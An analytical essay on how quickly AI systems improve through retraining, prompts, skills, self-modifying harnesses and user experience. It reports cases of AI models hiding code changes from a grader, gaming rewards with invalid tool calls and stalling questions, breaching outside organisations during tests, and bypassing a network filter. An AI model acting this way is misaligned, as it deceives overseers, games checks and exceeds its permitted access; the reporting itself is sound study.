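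Finally, the developer releases the model, and some users get it later than others. GPT-5.3-Codex came out on 5 February but wasn't available in OpenAI's API until 24 February. Axios reported that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and that paying ChatGPT users would get it "in the coming days".

Developers can start correcting some faults before they reach customers. During some training exercises, Anthropic saw Claude hide changes to code from the automated system that graded its work. Anthropic turned records of those sessions into a test, in which it asked models to summarise the work and checked whether they mentioned the hidden changes. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned them 96.2% of the time. When developers can provoke a fault before release, they may not have to wait for feedback from deployment. Feedback latency matters most for faults that depend on tools, habits or combinations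 of agents that the developer did not think to try.

The rollout dates are public, but the earlier steps are much harder to date. Anthropic's summary of Sonnet 5.5's training data mentions feedback and bug reports without giving their age. OpenAI's changelog dates new snapshots of its chat model but doesn't link them to particular complaints. An outsider can't calculate feedback latency for either company from these records.

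The age of the feedback behind a release can be very uncertain. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026, and according to 9to5Mac it was meant to correct ChatGPT's "cringe" tone. The correction took at most 82 days if the tone first became a problem with GPT-5.2, but it could have taken up to 208 days if the problem dated from the launch of GPT-5. The release interval before GPT-5.3 Instant was 26 days, but that doesn't show when the problem began.

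Releases can be close together even when feedback takes a long time to reach a new model, because developers work on several models at once. Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 within 15 days. It could hardly have trained and tested them one after another in that time, so most of the work must have overlapped. What customers learned about Opus 5.5 in its first six days probably came too late to shape Sonnet 5.5. Feedback from the week between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol probably also came too late to shape the later model.

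### How old the training data is

Anthropic publishes cutoff dates, which give some idea of how much of this time passes before release. In the next table, the dates up to Fable 5 come from an earlier and a later version of its help pages. The June 2026 dates come from two versions of its *Models overview*, one from before Fable 5.2 and one from after it. Anthropic gives only the month of each cutoff, so the last column counts from the end of that month, and the true figure could be up to about 30 days higher.

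| Model | Release | Data up to | Days from cutoff to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | July 2025 | 60 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | July 2025 | 76 |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | August 2025 | 85 |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | August 2025 | 158 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | January 2026 | 75 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | January 2026 | 117 |
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | January 2026 | 129 |
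| Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | June 2026 | 63 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | June 2026 | 84 |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | June 2026 | 132 |

The training data is two to three months old when the first models with a new cutoff come out, and it keeps ageing while later models reuse that cutoff. Fable 5.2 came out 69 days after Fable 5.1 with the same published cutoff. Across these ten models, the cutoff made only two large jumps, from August 2025 to January 2026 and then to June 2026. New weights came out every few weeks, but substantially newer general data arrived only about every five months.

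A model's published training-data cutoff can make its knowledge look more recent than it is. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* distinguishes this cutoff from the *reliable knowledge cutoff*, the date through which a model's knowledge is most complete. For Sonnet 4.5, the training-data cutoff was July 2025 and the reliable knowledge cutoff was January 2025. A likely reason for the gap is that people keep writing about events long after they happen, so the training data contains less about the final months before the cutoff.

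Anthropic doesn't apply the distinction consistently. Its help pages give August 2025 for Sonnet 4.6, while its developer documentation seems to give August 2025 as the reliable date and January 2026 as the end of the training data. The newest data was at least 170 days old at release if the training data ended in August, but may have been as little as 17 days old if it ended in January. The June 2026 dates in the table could be similarly ambiguous. TecAdmin labels the one for Fable 5.2 a "knowledge cutoff", so some of that model's training data may be newer.

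Feedback latency could be shorter or longer than any of these figures. A developer can write a post-training exercise about a fault it noticed last month without changing the main training data or the model's cutoff date. It can also leave a complaint unaddressed through three new cutoffs. Cutoffs show how recent a model's general knowledge of the world is, so they give a rough pace for anything it could learn only by reading, such as a new programming library or the ways people have started to use AI agents.

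### Several new checkpoints a day

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has shortened the whole loop to hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues give the company's own account in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. Composer is Cursor's coding model, and "RL" stands for reinforcement learning.

Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, which imitate a computer with a project and a task on it. Jackson and colleagues explain that it is easy to imitate the computer but hard to imitate its user, who may change their mind halfway through or reject working code because it is in the wrong style. They therefore train on sessions with real users instead.

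Each cycle begins with people using the current *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model's weights. The editor records what users do with the model's suggestions, and Cursor converts billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from these sessions into reward signals. Cursor uses these signals to adjust the weights, then tests the new checkpoint for anything that has become worse and deploys it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship several checkpoints in a day.

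The speed also makes the training work better, because feedback on a model is most useful for training that same model (*on-policy* training). If the weights have changed a lot since the sessions took place, the feedback concerns behaviour the model may no longer show, and training on it risks pushing some habits too far. With a five-hour cycle, almost all the data comes from the checkpoint that Cursor is about to update.

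Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the improved version, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and Cursor's post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are also close to what the training rewards, since Daily Dose of Data Science lists kept edits and dissatisfied replies as examples of the training signals. A model trained to have its edits kept should do better on that measure even if the code is no better a month later.

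Composer found ways to exploit the rewards as well. At first, Cursor threw out examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting those commands as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. The share of sessions with edits had begun to fall sharply when Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

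Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such exploits more likely but also easier to catch, because users who want their code to work will object, whereas a simulator records a higher score. The clarifying-questions example supports only part of this. Monitoring caught the problem, but people then had to understand it and rewrite the reward, and the post doesn't report how long that took. The five hours apply to failures that the reward already measures. If the reward measures the wrong thing, faster retraining reinforces the wrong behavior sooner, and correcting it depends on people noticing.

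The loop also relies on frequent, early signals. Jackson and colleagues note that most sessions are short enough for feedback to arrive within an hour of an edit. They also note that each update needs large batches because the signal is noisy, so a rare fault would contribute little to any one batch. If the model deletes a test and this leads to a crash three weeks later, the crash might not count against the model, because the user kept the edit. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to make feedback less frequent but clearer, because users will judge finished work instead of a single edit.

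Cursor had already used the method on Tab, its autocomplete model, which handled more than 400 million requests a day. The company called its approach unusual because it rolled out new models throughout the day and trained on the results. It is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. Such versions could learn some of the habits that a coding team now keeps in its instruction file, storing them in the weights within a day.

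### Pauses in training

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their reinforcement learning in August and September 2026. During a security evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic took a narrower step after finding that its own models had breached three organisations during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

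Both steps concerned training and testing, and customers could keep using the models already released. A pause like this lengthens the lag. If it moves a correction from 1 September to 15 September, every failure due to be fixed in that release becomes 14 days older, and customers have 14 more days to add tools, notes and working habits that no training has covered. Product changes can also continue. On 25 August, for example, Anthropic extended Claude's memory to work across ordinary chat and Cowork, its product for longer tasks.

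OpenAI's September pause went further, restricting the use of models as well as their training. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a pause in other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a trained model. During the pause, the agents it covered could not build up new lessons or working methods through tools. How far the pause affected paying customers is less clear, since on 29 September OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described as close to Astra in ability.

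That release also shows that the release table is a poor guide to the state of training. GPT-6.1 Sol came out only days after OpenAI announced the pause, presumably because its training was already complete. The August pause is just as hard to see in the table, because GPT-6 Astra followed GPT-5.6 after 56 days, a normal gap for OpenAI's leading model. The clearest trace is the absence of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI abandoned its release over safety problems, as Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) reports, and Astra users waited 75 days for new weights. Any corrections OpenAI had prepared for that version would have had to wait for GPT-6.2 Astra or reach users another way, such as through a filter or a changed instruction.

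Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after launch, and restored it on 1 July. It did not announce a pause in training. During those 19 days, customers could not develop new ways of working with either model, though they could still use Opus 4.8. Anthropic released Sonnet 5 the day before it restored access.

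## What prompts, tools and memory add while the weights stay fixed

A customer of OpenAI or Anthropic typically works with the same weights for a few weeks or months, and the system around those weights can improve throughout. This improvement is hard to measure in ordinary use because tasks, users and models all change together. Researchers can isolate it by testing the same model before and after changing its prompt, notes or harness. Their experiments have found large gains within hours, but the gains slow down, and some methods make the model perform worse.

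### Measuring gains in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after its first big training run and sorts them into five types. Tool techniques give the model a tool such as a calculator or web browser. Prompting techniques change the text it receives, for example by adding solved examples. Scaffolding divides the work among several copies of the model. Solution-choice techniques generate many answers and pick one, and data techniques produce better material for fine-tuning.

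To compare gains on different tests, they converted each one into training compute, in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model that took training compute C.
2. Add the technique and measure the score again.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C to get the compute-equivalent gain.

The third step is difficult because hardly anyone can afford to train a series of large models for the comparison. Davidson and colleagues instead searched published results for cases where a technique helped a small model more than extra size did. For example, Google's PaLM had versions with 62 billion and 540 billion weights. Both learned from the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times the compute to train. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, prompting the smaller version to reason step by step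 raised its score by more than moving to the larger version did. The compute-equivalent gain was therefore at least about 9.

Where they found no such pair, they sometimes extrapolated. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 and had probably taken ten times the compute to train. An agent design called LATS scored 39 points higher than an earlier design. If every 15-point gain requires ten times the training compute, LATS's gain was equivalent to multiplying that compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. They called this estimate very uncertain because it extrapolates a line through two points.

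Most of the techniques scored above 5, and many scored above 20. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure but thought the figures were informative taken together.

The measure is seriously flawed because it rises both when a technique works well and when extra training works badly. Suppose a technique adds 5 points to a test score. If ten times the training compute would add 10 points, the compute-equivalent gain is about 3. If it would add only 1 point, the gain is 100,000, even though the technique's effect is the same. The PaLM figure has a mild form of this problem. Google had trained the largest version on too little text for its size, so the benefit of scaling up looked smaller than it should have, and estimates for step-by-step reasoning were much lower with newer models.

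The measure is meaningless for some agents. No amount of extra training lets a model look up today's news without an internet connection, so there is no C′ to estimate. The figures are also probably too high, because researchers tend to publish results on the tests where their technique does best.

### Which techniques left the weights alone

Several of these techniques include some fine-tuning, so they are part of the developer's training loop and can't count as deployment-time gains. Sorting the main cases by whether they use fine-tuning gives a considerably different view of what prompts, tools and memory add.

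| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | About 2 to more than 26 | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on several tests, less on others | None | Up to 10 times higher |
| LATS agent | More than 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times higher |
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | 1 to more than 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
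| WebGPT (web browser) | More than 13 | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| A second model that grades 100 answers | More than 26 | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Carefully cleaned maths and science papers | About 5 to more than 67 | 10% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT (training on human preferences) | None to more than 3,900 | 0.3% | Unchanged |

The techniques that don't involve fine-tuning mostly need extra computation every time someone uses them. AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems, is an extreme case. With its weights fixed, a small version that generated a million candidate programs for each problem did better than a version trained with about 100 times as much compute that generated only a thousand.

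OpenAI built WebGPT by giving GPT-3 a web browser and fine-tuning the model on demonstrations of people using one. The effects of the tool and the training are easy to confuse here, because a browser looks like something a customer could connect without changing the weights.

The largest figure, InstructGPT's 3,900, also came from training. It is based on how often people preferred the model's answers, which is what the training rewarded. On many standard language tests, InstructGPT did little or no better than the original model.

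### One attempt at a rate

The size of each gain isn't enough to calculate a speed. Lifland, Becker and Campos made a rare attempt to estimate one in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They wanted to know how much more capable a model could become after its weights were published or stolen.

They ordered the techniques by date, then guessed how much each would add on an average task and how well it would combine with earlier ones. Among the tools, for example, they gave WebGPT a gain of 8. They gave a text-retrieval method a gain of 2 on its own, but it overlapped heavily with WebGPT, so they multiplied the 8 by 2 to the power 0.2, for a total of about 9. They then multiplied that total by Toolformer's gain of 7, raised to the power 0.3, to reach 16.

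By October 2023 the totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Multiplying them all together would give about 860 million, which assumes that no category makes another less useful. Lifland and his co-authors therefore put the categories in order from largest (C₀) to smallest (C₄) and gave each one less weight than the one before:

total = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

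The constant M lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how well the categories combine. With the preferred value of 0.6, the calculation is 169 × 161^0.6 × 45^0.36 × 44^0.216 × 16^0.13, or roughly 169 × 21 × 3.9 × 2.3 × 1.4, which is about 45,000.

| Constant M | Total by October 2023 | Growth, in orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,200 | 0.6 |
| 0.45 | 5,700 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 45,000 | 1.0 |
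| 0.8 | 2.4 million | 1.6 |

The central estimate is that these techniques multiplied a model's effective training compute by ten (one order of magnitude) each year. Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the number too seriously. They chose 0.6 by weighing arguments, checking a few combinations and using intuition, and the table shows how much depends on that choice.

They also warned that newer techniques tend to use more computing power when they run, which makes the trend too steep for anyone with a fixed budget. The literature leaves out techniques nobody has measured, which makes the trend too shallow, and they expected the two errors to roughly cancel. They also expected diminishing returns on any one model. In their example, no set of add-ons could in practice make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. By the end of the project they thought compute-equivalent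 gain had serious flaws and recommended that future work mostly track scores directly.

The inputs also have problems. The limit on running cost was meant to be 100 times the original, but the list includes LATS at about 160 times and the grading model at 200. The data total jumps from 30 to 134 at a technique that supposedly adds nothing to earlier ones. If it had stayed at 30 at that point, the overall total would be about 19,000 instead of 45,000.

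A bigger problem for measuring change between retrainings is that every technique in the tool and data categories requires fine-tuning, as do most in solution choice. Without fine-tuning, prompting stays at 45, scaffolding stays at 44, and solution choice falls to 1.5 for *majority voting*, in which the model answers many times and submits its most common answer. Combining these with the same formula, with M at 0.6, gives about 500.

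Prompting alone had already reached 26 in May 2020. Growth from 26 to 500 in just under three and a half years is a little under 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 2.4 a year. Values of M from 0.3 to 0.8 give between about 0.2 and 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. This estimate depends on the same guesses and on models from 2023 or earlier, but it is closer to a rate for fixed weights than the factor of ten is.

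### Breeding a better prompt

Lifland and colleagues called for experiments that keep the base model fixed. Researchers have since run many, but they usually report scores and not training compute.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that improves prompts through repeated trial and revision. The program runs the AI system on a few training tasks and records what happens, including the system's reasoning and any error messages. A language model then reads this record and the current prompt, and rewrites the prompt to fix what went wrong. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, the program scores it on a larger set and adds it to a pool of candidates. It then repeats the cycle with a prompt from the pool.

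GEPA picks the prompt to revise from all those that are best, or tied for best, on at least one task, so a prompt that handles an unusual case stays available. Always revising the best prompt overall tends to get stuck. In one run, that method found a single improvement and then failed to beat it for the rest of the search. Across four benchmarks, GEPA's rule gained 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

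Agrawal and his co-authors compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. They used Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on six benchmarks covering research questions, fact-checking, following instructions, protecting private information and maths. A *rollout* is one scored attempt at a task.

| Method | Average score | Rollouts per benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 45.2 | – |
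| Reinforcement learning | 48.9 | 24,000 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | About 3,900 on average |

Reinforcement learning did better on one of the six benchmarks, a set of problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. It raised the score from 27 to 38, while GEPA raised it to 32. This may be because a prompt can specify what a task requires, such as searching for the document that the first search missed, but can't so easily make a model better at mathematics. GEPA's lead on the instruction-following benchmark was larger than its gain of 1.7 points, because reinforcement learning left the model slightly worse there than it started.

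Prompts developed on one model also improved another, though by less than prompts developed on that model itself. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's overall score from 53.0 to 65.2 when it developed the prompts on that model. Prompts developed on Qwen3 8B and transferred unchanged raised it to 62.0, about three quarters of the gain. Half of the transferred gain came from HotpotQA alone. On AIME, the transferred prompt added 3 points, compared with 10 for the prompt developed on GPT-4.1 Mini.

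A prompt can also make a model much worse. When Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for harmful prompts, it found one that cut GPT-5 Mini's AIME score from 76% to 10%. The prompt still described the task correctly, but it added facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins.

### Accumulating written lessons

In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested ACE, a more systematic version of the lessons file that the coding team's assistant kept. One copy of the model attempts a task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns the lessons into short entries for a "playbook" that the model reads on later tasks. Each entry has counters for how often it helped or did harm. Ordinary software merges new entries into the playbook and removes duplicates.

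ACE avoids rewriting the whole playbook because a full rewrite had lowered accuracy in a test of an earlier method. In that test, the model rewrote all its notes after every task. By the sixtieth step, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, lower than the 63.7% it had scored with no notes.

The main experiment used DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which an agent completes tasks by writing code. The model averaged 42.4% in a standard harness and 59.4% with a playbook. Building the playbook took 357 rollouts and about two hours and forty minutes. In the same test, GEPA took 15 hours and reached 46.4%.

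The first pass through the training tasks added 14.4 points, and up to four more passes added only another 2.6. Converting 17 points in an afternoon to an annual rate would give an absurdly high figure, for much the same reason that Perreault measured such high rates for pots and beaks over short intervals.

ACE also depends on finding out whether an attempt worked. On AppWorld, the model still gained 14.8 points without access to correct answers, because it could see whether its code ran. It had no such signal when labelling terms in financial documents, and its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when it had to build its playbook as it went along without correct answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that misleading signals can pollute the playbook in such cases. A coding assistant would get much better evidence from engineers' corrections, provided they were consistent.

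The researchers repeated the process with GPT-5.1 and two open models and found gains each time. So a company switching models could probably build a useful new playbook in a few hours, but the repeats don't show that its old one would still work.

### Skills that models write for themselves

Many harnesses now let people store know-how as *skills*, folders of instructions and sometimes scripts that a model can open when a task requires them. If models could write good skills, a system could use them to build up knowledge much as a culture does.

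At first, models mostly couldn't write skills that improved their own results. *SkillsBench* (2026) compared performance on 87 tasks with no skills, with skills curated by people, and with skills written by a model. To test the model-written skills, one session wrote a skill for the task and a fresh session attempted the task with only that skill to help it. Across three combinations of model and harness, curated skills raised the pass rate by 18 to 25 points, while the models' own skills lowered it by 8 to 12 points. *SoK* (2026) summarises an earlier set of SkillsBench results, in which self-written skills lowered the pass rate by only 1.3 points compared with no skills.

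*FinSkillBench* (2026), a test of investment tasks, also found that self-written skills usually didn't help. The paper's explanation is that the agent had to work out what was worth knowing, write it down, reload it and finish the task within 12 turns, and that nothing checked whether its advice was any good. Skills that an agent kept, tested and corrected over many tasks might do better, but the benchmark didn't include them.

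*Skill∞* (2026) describes a method that does revise skills repeatedly. The researchers ran GPT-6 Luna on SkillsBench tasks, always in the same harness:

| Source of the skill | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| The model, in a single attempt | 42.9% |
| No skill | 45.5% |
| People | 56.4% |
| Repeated optimisation, without Skill∞'s self-improvement step | 55.9% |
| The full Skill∞ method | 60.7% |

Repeated optimisation almost matched the human-curated skills, and the method's recursive step added nearly 5 points more. The human-curated skills still did better in three of the eight subject areas. The earlier failures seem largely due to a lack of testing, since a model with fixed weights did benefit from automatically written skills once they were checked and revised.

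But more text doesn't always help. In the earlier SkillsBench results, focused skills of moderate length raised scores by 18.8 points, while exhaustive documentation lowered them by 2.9. That fits Anthropic's advice to keep instruction files short, though ACE did well with long playbooks of separate entries. According to *SkillJuror* (2026), research on larger skill libraries has found that agents can also fail by choosing the wrong skill, even when the amount of text isn't the problem. A growing library therefore needs to be well sorted.

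### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Notes and prompts change what a model reads. A coding agent can go further and change the software that runs it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind ACE, tested this in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so the researchers judged changes by coding tests instead.

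The system starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a weak version sometimes leads to a strong one.

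After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% of tasks solved. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, with the agents using o3-mini to solve the tasks. The improvements included better editing tools and a way for the agent to review its own proposed solutions. Runs did less well without the archive or when the original agent made all the changes.

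Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a basic agent to make improvements easy to see, so some of the 30 points probably came from rediscovering features that human engineers already build into their harnesses. They also report that the improvements carried over to other models, which suggests the changes were more than workarounds for one model's quirks.

This line of work has grown quickly. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several successors, including Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while it works on a task. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes a shift from tuning prompts and workflows around a fixed harness to editing the harness's code. In *Self-Harness* (2026), for example, a model's failed attempts are grouped by cause, and the same model proposes small changes to its harness for each group. Only changes that pass evaluation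 go into the next version.

Gains from searching for a better harness may not carry over to new tasks, because the search may fit the harness to quirks of the tasks it uses. *SoL-Pi* (2026) cites an evaluation that found only limited gains on tasks the search had not used, and it warns that gains look larger when the search and the final test share tasks.

A better harness may give a model new abilities or only make existing ones more reliable. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) sets out a way to tell which, by comparing the original and improved harnesses on *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task once in twenty attempts with the old harness and nearly every time with the new one, it could already do the task, and the new harness made it more reliable. If it never succeeds with the old harness, however many attempts it makes, the new one has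 probably added an ability. Gains in reliability alone would have a ceiling, reached when the system succeeds every time at every task its model can do.

### Moving to a new model

When a developer releases new weights, customers have to check whether their prompts, notes and skills still help. The closest evidence comes from experiments that move these between existing models.

*Learning by Doing* (2026) compiled skills from successful work by Claude Opus 5.5 and gave them to other models. On AppWorld, those models' pass rates rose from 68.5–92.7% to 87.3–98.0%, while Opus itself scored 97.3%. On a harder benchmark of banking tasks, their pass rates rose from 13.1–46.4% to 21.6–52.8%. The banking gains were less certain, because only four of the eight comparisons were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

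The student models could outperform their teacher. On a benchmark of business operations, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with the skills passed about 57% to 58% of tasks, compared with 53% for Opus. The comparison isn't quite even, because Opus attempted each task only once. But DeepSeek also improved on tasks that Opus had failed, so the skills evidently contained more than a record of particular answers.

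Notes don't always transfer this well between models. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) found that moving contexts from strong models to weak ones reduced performance, though its own method lost 4 to 7% less than earlier methods. A strong model may leave out steps that only a weaker model needs.

Upgrades usually go the other way, from a weaker model to a stronger one, which can make old notes redundant even if they are still correct. In the ACE experiment in 2025, DeepSeek-V3.1 without a playbook completed 63.7% of AppWorld's normal tasks and 41.5% of its harder ones. By late 2026, the models in *Learning by Doing* passed at least 68.5% with no skills. The two studies may not have used the same tasks or harness, but newer models seem to need a playbook less. Notes can't add 17 points to the score of a model that already passes 92.7% of tasks.

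New weights can also speed up improvements to the harness. *Meta-Harness* (2026) uses a coding agent to search for better harnesses by reading the code, scores and logs from earlier attempts. Its developers think this became practical only around early 2026, after coding agents had improved considerably. The model in the harness can stay the same throughout the search, but how quickly the search finds improvements depends partly on how recently the coding agent was trained.

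## How users, organisations and groups of agents get more from the same model

Outside the laboratory, people gain experience while new models arrive every few weeks. If their results improve over six months, the cause may be what they learned, a newer model or an updated harness, and few field studies can separate these effects.

### Letting an agent work for longer

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code works before it stops, whether because it has finished, has a question or the user has interrupted it. The median length of these stretches, called turns, was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

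Opus 4.5 came out in the middle of this period, on 24 November, but the trend didn't jump. Anthropic argues that it would have jumped if the length of turns depended only on what the models could do. Anthropic suggests that heavy users came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product also improved. It concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

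The smooth trend is weaker evidence than it looks. A better model could still produce a gradual rise, because users don't all switch on release day and the chart shows a seven-day average. The mix of users matters too. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, read the same chart as showing a rebound when Opus 4.6 came out, which would mean at least one release made a visible difference.

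Anthropic also found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for trouble. Everyone in the approval comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, so even the most experienced had made this change within five months.

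This comparison doesn't fully separate users' learning from the effect of newer models either. Users with hundreds of sessions reached that point later, when better models were available, and people who disliked the tool had probably left by then. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some of the change may just be users changing that setting. Anthropic's figures for its own staff have a similar problem. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, and the number of times staff stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, but Anthropic also released Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 during those months.

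### Experience with the tool and knowledge of the task

Anthropic's (2026) Economic Index report on learning curves largely avoids the problem of changing models by studying conversations from a single week, 5 to 12 February 2026. It compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The difference fell to about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, and was about 4 points when Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the country and the type of use.

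So differences between models don't explain the advantage. But early adopters may always have been better at this kind of work, and people who got poor results may have given up before February. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities. Following the same people over time as they use the same model would be a better test of learning.

Experience also didn't always lead people to delegate more. In these conversations, longer-standing users were less likely to hand over a whole task and more likely to refine the work with Claude. Programmers can let an agent work on its own because tests will catch many of its mistakes, but a person drafting a report may get more from going back and forth.

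Knowing the subject seems to matter more than long experience with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated how well each user understood the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a novice. Novices' sessions reached "verified success", which requires evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

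These comparisons were between sessions in the same month, on similar work of similar value, which removes much of the influence of new models. But they mostly measure knowledge people already had, and an accountant's understanding of accounts doesn't improve much between two releases of Claude. Claude also judged expertise from the session itself, including who corrected whom, so a session that went well could have made its user look more expert.

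The same report found that over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average task rose by 27%. New models, new users and practice could all have contributed.

### One company's attempt to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and it is merged when it is accepted. Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

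That ratio reflects everything that changed at the company. To estimate how much was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it with the output of colleagues whose use didn't change in the same months. Their preferred model is, in simplified form:

ln(pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of the month + 0.11 × U + 0.025 × ln(1 + L)

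U is 1 in months when the developer uses AI and 0 otherwise. L is the number of lines AI had written for that developer up to the previous month. The 0.11 means output rose by about 12% when someone started using AI. The last term represents accumulated use and grows slowly, since doubling L adds less than 2% to output. At April 2026 levels of use, the two terms add up to 0.38, which corresponds to 1.46 times the output.

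In a less strict statistical model that didn't adjust for each calendar month, output was 1.51 times its earlier level after three months of AI use, 1.55 times after six and 1.99 times after nine. The announcement had little immediate effect.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the company's spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and its spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, so some of what looks like learning may be people running the agent much more.

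The study also cannot show how much of the gain came from better models. The monthly adjustment removes changes that affected everyone, but a better model helps only the people who use it. Developers' accumulated use rose while the models were improving, so some of the models' contribution could be mistaken for a benefit of practice. Productive developers also accumulate more AI-written lines because they produce more code.

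He and colleagues tried to separate the two by estimating how output changed at each release. The results were implausible, with output falling 12% after Sonnet 4.5 and a further 19% after Opus 4.5, then rising 85% after Opus 4.6. When they tested a pretend release in August 2025, output appeared to fall by 21%. They wrongly describe August as a month without a launch, since Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 both came out then. But neither model is likely to have cut a company's output by a fifth, so the test still suggests the estimates were picking up other trends.

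### Practice or better models

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a much larger study, attributes most of the growth over time to new models. Demirer, Musolff and Yang used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

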